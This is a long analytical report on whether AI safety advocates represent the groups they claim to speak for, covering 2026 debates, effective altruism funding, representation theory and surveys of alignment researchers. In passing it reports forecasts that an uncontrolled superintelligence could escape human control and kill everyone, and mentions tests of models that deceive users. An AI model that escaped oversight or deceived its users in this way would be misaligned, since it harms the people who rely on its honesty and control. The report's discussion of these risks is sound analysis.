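# Whom AI safety advocates speak for, and whether leaving groups out creates opposition

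## AI safety advocates, their critics and the groups said to be left out

AI safety advocates are the researchers, funders, campaigners and company staff who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, above all harm from people losing control of it. They say they act for everyone, because such a catastrophe would harm everyone. Critics on the left, on the right and in poorer countries dispute this, saying that a narrow set of people decides which dangers count and what sort of future is worth protecting, while large parts of humanity have no say. Specialists had argued about this for years before the debate reached a mass audience in September 2026.

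On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after three years as a researcher there and at its rival OpenAI. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger estimates a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade (Fortune, 2026).

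Sceptics have long suspected that warnings about AI's dangers serve to make AI products look all-powerful, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), carried by ETV Bharat. Coxon's case fits that suspicion poorly. He left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what competition would lead it to do later. His testimony is good evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

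Part of Coxon's complaint was about who decides. In the translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper report, he called accepting the race and entering its endgame an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its staff chat service. Opponents made much the same complaint about the advocates. Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reported that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, argued that they were trying to seize control of AI from ordinary Americans. President Trump called the warnings a hoax. Forlini objected that Coxon had frightened the public without telling people what to do.

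### The factions

Later that month the American public broadcaster NPR sorted people in the debate into camps in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, which Texas Public Radio carried. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster, with few government restrictions, because they believe it will bring medical advances and higher living standards. The "tech right" agrees and adds that regulation would let China overtake the United States. NPR places the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in this second camp, along with David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

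The populist right disagrees with them. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson worry about jobs, the political power of technology companies, child safety and threats to religious and traditional values. In September Bannon appeared with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference in Washington to call for significant restrictions on AI, but their proposals differed. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, whereas Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and an end to China's access to American AI.

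NPR distinguishes "safetyists", who fear catastrophe and campaign for regulation, from effective altruists, who pay for much of the work. Its examples of safetyists are Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The distinction is hard to maintain. NPR lists Holden Karnofsky as an effective altruist because he founded a large grant-maker, but he now works at Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the same list, is known for arguing for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity. This report uses "AI safety advocates" for people on both lists.

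The AI ethics camp focuses on harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Its best-known member is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. The last camp NPR describes sees AI as "normal technology", powerful but ordinary, and rejects both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts.

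People's positions on such maps change. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down, according to *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a New York Times guide in Business Standard. Like Altman, most of those who warn of disaster work in AI companies, universities or both, according to *Doomers and boosters*, an article by the news agency AFP in The Standard. So some of the people who claim to speak for humanity about the danger are also building the technology they call dangerous, which their critics call hypocrisy.

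### What the advocates ask for, and where their money came from

Three terms recur in AI safety advocates' demands. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A superintelligence is an AI system more capable than humans in practically every domain. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the intended aims or values.

The most modest demands are for testing, outside audits and legal safety requirements for the most capable models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further and called for a slower pace across the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks, went further still in the autumn of 2025 with a one-sentence call for a ban on superintelligence. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for the ban to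 stay in place until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gives the public a veto in principle, but the statement does not specify how to judge whether the public has agreed.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from left and right. The Center is an advocacy organisation, but the names support this description. A list of signatories cannot show who wrote the letter or who sets the priorities of the organisations behind it.

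Those organisations owe a great deal to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. Academics at Oxford, including William MacAskill, developed it about fifteen to twenty years ago, drawing on the ideas of the philosopher Peter Singer. It focused at first mainly on global poverty. Its interest in AI follows from its method of looking for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. If future people count, extinction would be an enormous loss, and for years hardly anyone worked on the possibility that AI might cause it.

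Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, identifies effective altruism donors including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gave through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to develop Skype. She reports that donors from the movement also helped to finance the start of Anthropic. Many members of the AI safety community arrived through effective altruism, according to Frazier (2024) in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that Amodei, an early figure in the movement, now keeps his distance from it.

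Frazier does not think this makes the community insular. He points to effective altruist chapters around the world, to members who are lawyers and biologists as well as computer scientists, and to officials who have taken up the community's concerns. But his examples of those officials all come from rich places: the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan.

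The movement's funding gives critics another reason for distrust. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and once the movement's most visible donor, is serving 25 years in prison for fraud. From the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that longtermism in particular gives the very rich a moral excuse for gathering wealth and power, though it grants that some effective altruists fund worthy projects.

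### How safety and ethics came to look like rivals

"AI safety" used to mean practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023). By 2023 the phrase also meant preventing catastrophe, and researchers who study present harms had grown wary of it. An open letter in March of that year made the tension public.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also requested independent audits, liability for harm and ways to tell real media from synthetic. Its central appeal was a series of questions about machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", followed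 by a demand that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about such machines. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected the letter in a reply published on 31 March by the DAIR Institute (2023), Gebru's research organisation. They accepted some of its recommendations, including the one on synthetic media, but objected to the rest as hype that drew attention away from worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, and said the same of academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wrote that immigrants at automated borders, women, artists, gig workers and the workers who filter disturbing model outputs "should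 have a say in this conversation". Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The critics overstated one point when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media, since they had just endorsed its proposal on that subject. Their question about who should take part was harder to answer, because the letter called for AI laboratories and independent experts to draft safety rules and gave no role to the people the systems affect. The gap between the advocates and their critics widened that May, when more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind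 (Goudarzi, 2023).

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the division between AI ethics and AI safety a false binary in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024). They argue that neither community trusts AI companies to regulate themselves, and that the two support many of the same policies. Members of each community disagree with one another, and neither label describes accelerationists, open-source developers, regulators or the "majority world". People across political parties and demographic groups also believe that uncontrollable AI is a risk.

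In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the AI safety and AI ethics communities differ. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control. Ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future, and much of the disagreement over money and urgency follows from that. The two communities also differ in their values, as safety work tends to prioritise the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work prioritises those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Bristow and colleagues accept that differences of background and privilege may partly explain these values, which is close to what the ethics critics allege, but they do not measure the effect. They say in the published abstract that they drew heavily on press articles, blogs and social media, so their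 account is a guide to what each side says about the other, but it cannot show how common those opinions are.

### The groups and the people who speak up for them

Critics have by now named a good many groups that the advocates are supposed to have left out:

- Racial minorities: ethics researchers, as Bristow and colleagues report, trace the focus on extinction to a lack of care about algorithmic harms that fall mainly on minorities.
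- Women: the same critics describe the safety field as mostly highly educated white men, and the DAIR statement lists women among those whom AI systems affect most.
- Workers: the DAIR authors name gig workers, artists and the people who filter model outputs.
- Religious people and conservatives: Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, from a partisan American newsletter, accuses the movement of putting family, God and country below "utility".
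- The Global Majority, meaning the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania: Bristow and colleagues count the "majority world" as a group outside both camps, and fair access to the technology worldwide as a subject that neither camp covers well.
- The old and the ill: Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", in a passage quoted in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI*. He means deaths that faster progress would have prevented, and the old and the ill have most to lose if he is right.
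- The general public: Sankar says that advocates want to take control of AI away from it.

Some of these spokesmen do not belong to the group they speak for. Andreessen invests in technology, and Sankar is an executive at a company that sells it. They may still be right, but the question they put to the advocates also applies to them.

The Future of Life Institute has tried to widen its alliances. In March 2026 it announced a declaration with faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, presented the declaration as the principles of a growing movement. The preamble to the institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) raises concerns about family, faith and community, and warns of an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity. Three years earlier, the DAIR authors had accused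 the institute itself of sympathy with such a posthuman future.

Arguments about whom AI safety advocates speak for tend to merge three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the groups said to be left out are in fact excluded, which depends on who works in the field, which harms it studies and who sits on the bodies that make decisions. The second is whether exclusion causes opposition. The sides as they stood in September 2026 give some reason to doubt that it does, because Andreessen and Sacks oppose the advocates despite having influence, while unions and faith groups have joined the advocates in demanding human control of AI. The third is what inclusion achieves. A coalition can gain signatories without changing any decisions, so the evidence has to come from what policymakers, companies or the public did differently afterwards.

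## What it takes to represent a group, and who works in AI safety

Anyone who says that AI safety advocates leave a group out assumes that there is some way to include it. Political theorists have argued for decades about what including a group requires. They were mostly thinking of parliaments, but much of their work also applies to people who weren't elected.

### What representatives do, and who checks them

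Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the usual starting point, distinguishes descriptive from substantive representation. In descriptive representation, a body represents a group by containing members of it, or people like them. John Adams called for this in 1776 when he wrote that an American assembly should be a portrait of the people in miniature. In substantive representation, a person or body represents a group by acting in its interests, whether or not they resemble its members. A childless man who steers a law on maternity pay through parliament represents working mothers substantively but not descriptively.

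Pitkin thought that acting for a group mattered more than resembling it. In her view, a representative may sometimes go against what the group wants if he judges that doing what it wants would harm it, but he then owes the group a good explanation. If he is constantly at odds with the group, he has stopped representing it.

She also examined two formal checks. Authorisation means the group gives someone the right to act for it before they do so. Accountability means the group can afterwards demand reasons, and punish or remove a representative who fails it. An election provides both, so someone who speaks for humanity without being elected starts with neither.

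In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward starts his account of representation with the representative claim rather than with elections. A representative claim is an assertion that one speaks for a group, which the group can accept or reject. Making one involves describing the group, and the description is always selective. In an open letter on extinction, for example, "humanity" is a population that wants above all to survive. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover may not recognise himself in that description. Saward also noted that the audience for a claim need not be the group it describes, so the audience's approval is little evidence of whether the group accepts the claim.

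In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017), Laura Montanaro applied this to self-appointed representatives, people who speak for a group without being elected. She asks whom they affect and who can in practice authorise or punish them. If these are the same people, the representative can have some democratic legitimacy without an election. A charity that speaks for villagers but answers only to its donors lacks that legitimacy, however good its work. AI safety advocates outside government are self-appointed in this sense whenever they speak for humanity, as are the ethics researchers who speak for gig workers and the software executive who speaks for ordinary Americans.

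### Who counts as affected

Montanaro's questions draw on an older idea, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle explains why a factory's neighbours may speak at a planning hearing although they own no shares. Taken literally, it gives too many people a say. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but none of them should get a vote on it. Supporters therefore have to say which interests entitle a person to take part, and they disagree.

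The main difficulty is that the principle is circular. Before anyone votes, somebody has to list the people the decision affects. But who is affected depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who is on the list. Robert Goodin set out the problem in 2007, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. He proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which comes close to giving the whole world a vote on everything. No planning hearing can work that way, so in practice a government, a company or a conference organiser draws up the list, which gives it a good deal of power.

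The all-affected principle is harder to apply to AI than to most issues. A decision to train a more powerful model might put a translator in Manila out of work and bring a patient in Leeds treatment sooner. If the advocates are right, it might also kill them both. How much say each should have depends on which of these forecasts one believes, and the parties disagree about that. The principle gives all of them a reason to demand a hearing, but it doesn't settle whose forecast should determine who is included.

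### A doctor, a campaigner and a donor

Suppose a doctor finds the first signs of an epidemic and warns a town. Nobody authorised her, and she may have little in common with the townspeople, but neither fact counts against her, because others can check what she reports. Dr Stockmann is in a similar position in Henrik Ibsen's *An Enemy of the People* (1882). He discovers that the baths his town depends on are contaminated. The townspeople, who would have to pay for new pipes and do without visitors for two years, turn on him.

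The doctor is right about the water even though people are angry with him, but that does not entitle him to decide who should pay for the pipes. A warning needs evidence, while a plan that burdens other people also needs consent from them or from someone they have chosen. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is a warning, but a moratorium on large AI systems is a plan that needs this consent.

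A campaigner for future generations is in a harder position because the people she speaks for cannot appoint her, contradict her, dismiss her or sit in any assembly. It is also uncertain who they will be, since what people do now will affect who is born. She can still act in their interests where these are easy to guess, such as their need for breathable air. Beyond that, she is partly inventing what they would want, and any rival can invent something different. Wales addresses this with a Future Generations Commissioner, whom ministers appoint under a 2015 law. The unborn have not authorised the commissioner, but living voters can hold the ministers to account for the appointment.

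A rich donor who speaks for the poor has no such excuse, because the poor are alive and can answer. The singer Bono once said that he represented Africans who had no voice, and admitted that they had not asked him to. Such a donor may do much good, but he still falls short of Montanaro's test if the people he helps cannot refuse the help, complain about it or change it.

Organizations can do better. In 2019 the research group IDinsight asked people in Ghana and Kenya how they would weigh saving lives at different ages against raising incomes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism, took the answers into account when it revised its own weights. This gave Ghanaians and Kenyans some influence over what GiveWell counted as a benefit, though not control over GiveWell itself.

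An advocate can therefore pass several tests without an election. She can publish her evidence so that opponents can check it. She can say exactly whom she claims to speak for, and avoid presenting a warning as a mandate. If the group can answer, she can ask it, publish the reply and show what she changed as a result. She can also give people outside her circle some power to penalise her, for instance by letting members vote out a board.

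A lone advocate cannot show that the group she speaks for authorised her, and one person cannot reflect the makeup of a whole group. AI safety advocates are justified in warning everyone, but the public has not authorised them to speak on its behalf. The Future of Life Institute partly acknowledged this by making public support a condition for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence.

### Who answers the surveys

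AI safety has no membership roll that would show whether the field as a whole resembles the people it speaks for. The most direct evidence is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which was published for AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. A much larger survey covers effective altruism, through which many people entered AI safety.

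| | Alignment researchers, 2024 | Effective altruists, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 125 | 2,078 |
| Men | 84% | 69% |
| Age | Most under 30 | Median 31 |
| On the left | About 55% | 70% |
| On the right | 4 people | 4.5% |

Berg and colleagues also write that men outnumber women by about nine to one. That ratio fits the 84 percent figure for men only if about 9 percent of respondents were women and the remaining 7 percent gave another answer or none. In that case, the sample contained about a dozen women.

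Conservatives were even scarcer, at four people out of 125, or about 3 percent, whereas more than a third of Americans call themselves conservative in Gallup's polls. The comparison is rough, because not all the researchers are American and many wrote in their own political labels. Still, these numbers support the complaint that the field has hardly any conservatives at least as strongly as they support the better-known complaint about women. Berg and colleagues warn that the shortage could cause problems as more safety work turns into policy advocacy.

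In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, three-quarters of respondents identified as white, down from 88.5 percent in 2017, and about 10 percent identified as Asian. The share of men has hardly changed since 2018. Almost 30 percent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

In 2019, 86 percent of the 2,513 people who gave valid answers called themselves agnostic, atheist or non-religious, according to Rethink Charity, which ran the survey then. Later rounds up to 2022 showed little change, and the organisers did not ask about religion in 2024. Most of the world's people belong to a religion, so the movement is very unusual on this measure.

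There is less evidence about country. London and the San Francisco Bay Area are the largest hubs for effective altruists, and the share in Washington has grown. The alignment researchers named employers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which are in the United States and Britain, but the people who work there may come from anywhere.

### How far to trust the numbers

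AE Studio found nearly all its alignment researchers through a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. It offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Such a post tends to miss researchers who publish in academic journals and don't read LessWrong, so the survey may make the field look more uniform than it is. The survey did reach people with influence, as 18 percent of respondents said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

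The larger survey has a similar weakness. The *Demographics* chapter by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that later ran the survey, explains that many people do not respond, response rates probably differ between groups, and nobody has a complete count of effective altruists to check the sample against. Even changes from year to year may come from changes in who responds. About 40 percent fewer people took part in 2024 than in 2022, so the fall in the white share may reflect who dropped out as well as who joined.

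A dispute about another AE Studio survey shows how much the sample can matter. The company surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause. About 35 percent disagreed that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was a good thing, and about 30 percent agreed. In the discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher from the larger survey replied that its data suggested the opposite. Among more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations, AI risk and pandemic prevention ranked highest. The two surveys also worded their questions differently. If two samples of committed members can give different results on the movement's priorities, no single figure for "what effective altruists think" deserves much confidence.

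The demographic figures are more reliable than that, because different sources agree on the direction. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, had four men for every woman among its trainees and twelve for every woman among its mentors. Among applicants, the ratio fell from 4.6 men per woman that winter to 2.6 the following summer. Mentors were thus much more heavily male than applicants. All these figures date from 2024 or earlier.

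Roughly 80 percent of software engineers and physicists are men, so an alignment field that is 84 percent male looks much like the professions from which it recruits. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes AI research in general as dominated by white and Asian, English-speaking men. AI safety did not create that problem, though it persists there. The field's lack of religious and conservative members is harder to explain by recruitment from engineering alone, and is probably due in part to effective altruism and the forums.

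### How the field recruits and persuades

Two fields with the same proportion of men can differ in how open they are to outsiders. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety's openness in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe the field as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as Ahmed's collaborators on the research.

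They trace how it works in four places: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group to talk about ethics. There she reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more capable than people, and starts following online forums. She chooses a career that the community recommends and takes a job building language models. By then her friends, her reading and her idea of which problems matter all come from the same community.

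In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund expanded this network with grants to many of the community's organisations, researchers and media projects. The fund collapsed with his exchange, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still strong, with members spread across companies, universities and policy organisations. They argue that outsiders can't judge the community's claims to knowledge without understanding how those claims have fused with its moral convictions.

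This account explains well how people come to share a view, but it is weaker evidence that the field is unusually closed. Every established science has its own journals, prizes and career paths, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who argue that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in print. Readers of Ahmed and colleagues' paper were therefore probably already sceptical of AI safety.

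Some insiders made a similar complaint in stronger words. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what mistakes their community had made. Eight said it was too insular. Two of them thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics on the grounds that extinction mattered infinitely more. Others said that too much work appeared only on the community's own forums, where it got less review than in a journal, or that the community's jargon put newcomers off.

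Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, complained that safety researchers treated "human values" as a list that common sense could supply. She said social scientists would have told them that norms arise from interactions between people and keep changing. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the safety community's isolation was deliberate. She thought its founders wanted to work with people who thought like them and to keep out those they considered stupid.

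McLean asks readers to take the results lightly. He chose his interviewees partly for their range of opinion and partly because he could reach them, and all of them accepted to some degree that AI might threaten human existence. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, was available, although several interviewees criticised it. The other nine interviewees did not necessarily disagree with the eight who complained, since the subject did not come up in every conversation.

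The eight complained about disciplines, publishing habits and language, and hardly mentioned the sex, race or nationality of their colleagues. A field could recruit equal numbers of men and women from every continent and still have all of these problems if the recruits had all read the same books. Many in the field seem to want more intellectual variety. In the AE Studio survey, more than 55 percent agreed that alignment should draw on more disciplines, but they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm.

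Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world outside the universities. This isolation freed them from academia's burdens, but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

### From composition to bias

Critics use the make-up of the field as evidence about its conclusions. Put step by step, their argument runs as follows:

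1. People who work on AI safety are much alike in background.
2. People who are much alike overlook harms that none of them lives through.
3. The field's priorities are therefore skewed towards dangers that could reach its own members.

Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers think safety researchers believe they take the most impartial view possible, but that such a secular and affluent group will see humanity's interests from its own position. The ethics researchers say that preventing extinction appeals to elites as a cause because extinction is one of the few ways AI could hurt them.

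The surveys give fairly good support to the claim that people in AI safety are alike in sex, politics and religion. They give less support for race and hardly any for country, at least among alignment researchers.

The claim that similar people overlook what they do not live through is true often enough to take seriously. Casper and colleagues give the example of India. Western researchers who study whether AI systems are fair tend to concentrate on race and gender. Caste, religious conflict and the country's 22 official languages matter a great deal in India, but a researcher who has never lived there may not think to test for them. Krueger, a co-author of the paper and one of McLean's interviewees, has worked on AI safety for years, so people in the field make the argument from composition too, not only its opponents. He and his co-authors use it to urge governments to look for evidence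 of AI's dangers instead of waiting for researchers to supply it.

But the claim has exceptions, and effective altruism is a large one. Its members come mainly from comfortable backgrounds, yet its first cause was poverty in countries where few of them had lived. The movement also counts the suffering of farm animals among its main causes, and about 46 percent of those who answered the 2024 survey were vegetarian or vegan. People can care about harms they will never suffer, but they find it harder to know the details of those harms or what the sufferers would choose. That is a weakness in substantive representation as Pitkin defined it, because a representative who does not know what a group wants cannot respond to it.

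The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a field of similar people will have skewed priorities. Some evidence suggests that different people would choose different work. In the AE Studio survey, women disagreed with men on basic questions, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background. Among 719 applicants to MATS who gave their gender, AI governance drew the highest share of women, and research on the inner workings of models drew the highest share of men. But these are people who already want to prevent catastrophe and differ over how to do it, so the findings don't show that a field with more women would put discrimination above extinction.

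Other causes could produce the same priorities. Anyone who expects AI to become uncontrollable might rank the dangers as safety researchers do, whatever their background. Money and careers matter as well. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to performance appeared far more often than users' rights and ethical principles. They see this as a sign of the research community's culture, but they also show how deeply technology companies are involved in AI research, and company money could explain the pattern just as well. A fair test of whether background shapes priorities would compare researchers who agree about the probability of catastrophe but differ in background. Counting which groups safety papers mention would show more directly what the field has missed, but not why.

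### When shared experience matters

Jane Mansbridge gave the most careful account of when a group needs people like itself in the room, in a 1999 article with the title *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women? A Contingent "Yes"*. She did not think that every group needs this all the time. It costs something, because it encourages the idea that all women or all black people have the same interests. Voters may also watch a representative less closely if she resembles them. Mansbridge thought the price worth paying under four conditions:

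- The group distrusts outsiders, with good reason, and will not speak frankly to them.
- The issue is so new that the group's interests in it have not yet taken a settled form, so nobody can simply look them up.
- Others have long treated members of the group as unfit to govern, and seeing them govern would change that.
- The group has suffered discrimination and does not regard the institution as legitimate without members of its own.

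AI meets the condition about newness better than almost any other subject. Trade unions have a settled position on overtime, but until very recently they had none on machines that might do all of their members' work. With no settled position to rely on, a representative has to work out what her group would want as proposals come up, and her own experience is often her best guide. The distrust is also present, as the replies to the 2023 pause letter showed.

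Mansbridge was writing about legislatures, however, which make binding decisions for everyone. Her conditions apply most strongly to the bodies that decide what governments and companies will do about AI. They apply less to a laboratory that tests whether a model deceives its users, because the results should be the same whoever runs the test.

The usual defence of the field is that the truth of an argument does not depend on who makes it. If an AI system more capable than people would escape their control, it would do so regardless of how many of the researchers who predicted it were men. Bristow and colleagues report a similar reply from researchers inside and outside the field, who say that catastrophic risks deserve careful study whatever one thinks of the other beliefs of those who first raised them.

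This is a sound defence of particular claims, because counting the women in a field can't refute its forecasts. But a choice of what to study isn't true or false in the same way. A field could publish only true papers and still miss a question that someone else would have asked.

The defence also works best where outsiders can check the argument for themselves, for example by repeating an experiment on a model. They can't check an estimate that the world has a 10 percent chance of ending that way, so the public has to rely partly on the researchers' judgement. If people join a field because they already believe in the danger, and then learn from the same few writers, agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who formed their opinions independently.

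Four of McLean's interviewees worried that many colleagues had adopted the views of a small elite, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and one suspected that people often deferred to others without realising it. Hiring more women or more Brazilians would help only if the new hires had formed their views elsewhere.

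## Whether a threat to everyone needs no separate representatives

AI safety advocates have an answer to the complaint that they are too much alike to speak for everyone. When the danger is extinction, they reply, it makes no difference whether a spokesman resembles the people he speaks for. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A superintelligence that nobody controls could kill everyone.
2. Dead people have no other interests left to serve.
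3. AI safety advocates work to prevent such a disaster.
4. They therefore serve every group, whoever they are themselves.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has called the competition to build superintelligence a suicide race rather than an arms race, because everyone loses if anyone loses control. Hinton compares the danger to nuclear war, which the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate to avoid because both would have lost. When an article in Transformer recommended "centering the most impacted", a reader replied that this made no sense for extinction, which "maximally impacts everyone".

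If the argument works, surveys of who works in AI safety matter much less. A field made up entirely of secular Californian men could still substantively represent a Nigerian grandmother, because keeping her alive serves her interests.

### How likely the catastrophe is

The first step is only the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone. An asteroid could too, but few people change how they live because of it. The argument works only if the probability is high enough to compete with people's other concerns. Hubinger's 10 percent would be enough, but many AI ethics researchers think the chance is negligible.

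There is a standard way to think about such estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the condition that his argument is sound. The full estimate has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

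The test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator for which physicists had calculated a tiny risk of disaster. When a calculated risk is that small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can be far larger than the risk, so the calculation gives little reassurance.

With AI, the correction usually lowers the estimates instead, because they start high. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 20 percent, and without that argument the estimate would be 0.1 percent. Someone who gives the argument an even chance of being sound should put the risk at about 10 percent, and someone who gives it one chance in a hundred should put the risk at about 0.3 percent. Only very strong doubt about the advocates' reasoning would therefore defeat their case.

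Toby Ord, the first author of that paper, later estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, with AI as the largest contributor. He also wrote that his case for AI risk was more speculative than his case for any other major risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that journalists repeatedly mistake his figure for the chance of extinction, although it also covers disasters that people would survive. The mistake matters here because the second step of the argument applies only if everyone dies. Cremer and Kemp also criticise Ord for relying on a survey of machine-learning researchers. The Transformer reader argues that experiments by Anthropic and Redwood Research have since demonstrated problems that were theoretical in 2021. Such experiments make loss of control more credible, but further argument is needed to show that a misbehaving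 model could lead to everyone's death.

People who agree on the probability could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) raised this problem with physics experiments. Managers of experimental facilities chose which scientists to consult, and those scientists applied their own standards of acceptable risk, which might not match the public's. Physicists' expertise in particle collisions gives them no special authority on how large a chance of destruction everyone else should accept.

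### When survival comes first

The second step is true of the dead, but people choose while they are alive and face a risk of death. Suppose a safety rule lowers a woman's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and she otherwise has 40 years to live. On average, the rule is worth 0.4 years of life to her, or about five months. A ten-point reduction would be worth four years, and a reduction of a hundredth of a point would be worth a day and a half.

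She may reasonably accept heavy losses to gain four years of life, but she won't accept them for a day and a half. So if a safety measure is certain to harm her now, for example by eliminating her job, survival takes priority only when the measure reduces the risk enough. Counting only her own life understates the benefit, since most people also care whether their children and their country outlive them. That makes safety more valuable, but not infinitely so, and a person with urgent troubles can still rank them higher without misunderstanding her own interests.

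### A shared goal and an uneven bill

Advocates intend to prevent disaster, but the argument also requires their work to do so. Some of them build the systems they fear. Cremer and Kemp object that Ord recommended research into safe, human-level AI over moratoriums or surveys of citizens, even though he thought AI the greatest danger of the century. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) finds that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. A safety technique that makes a launch tolerable to such developers could therefore bring it forward, so spreading these techniques may not always reduce the danger.

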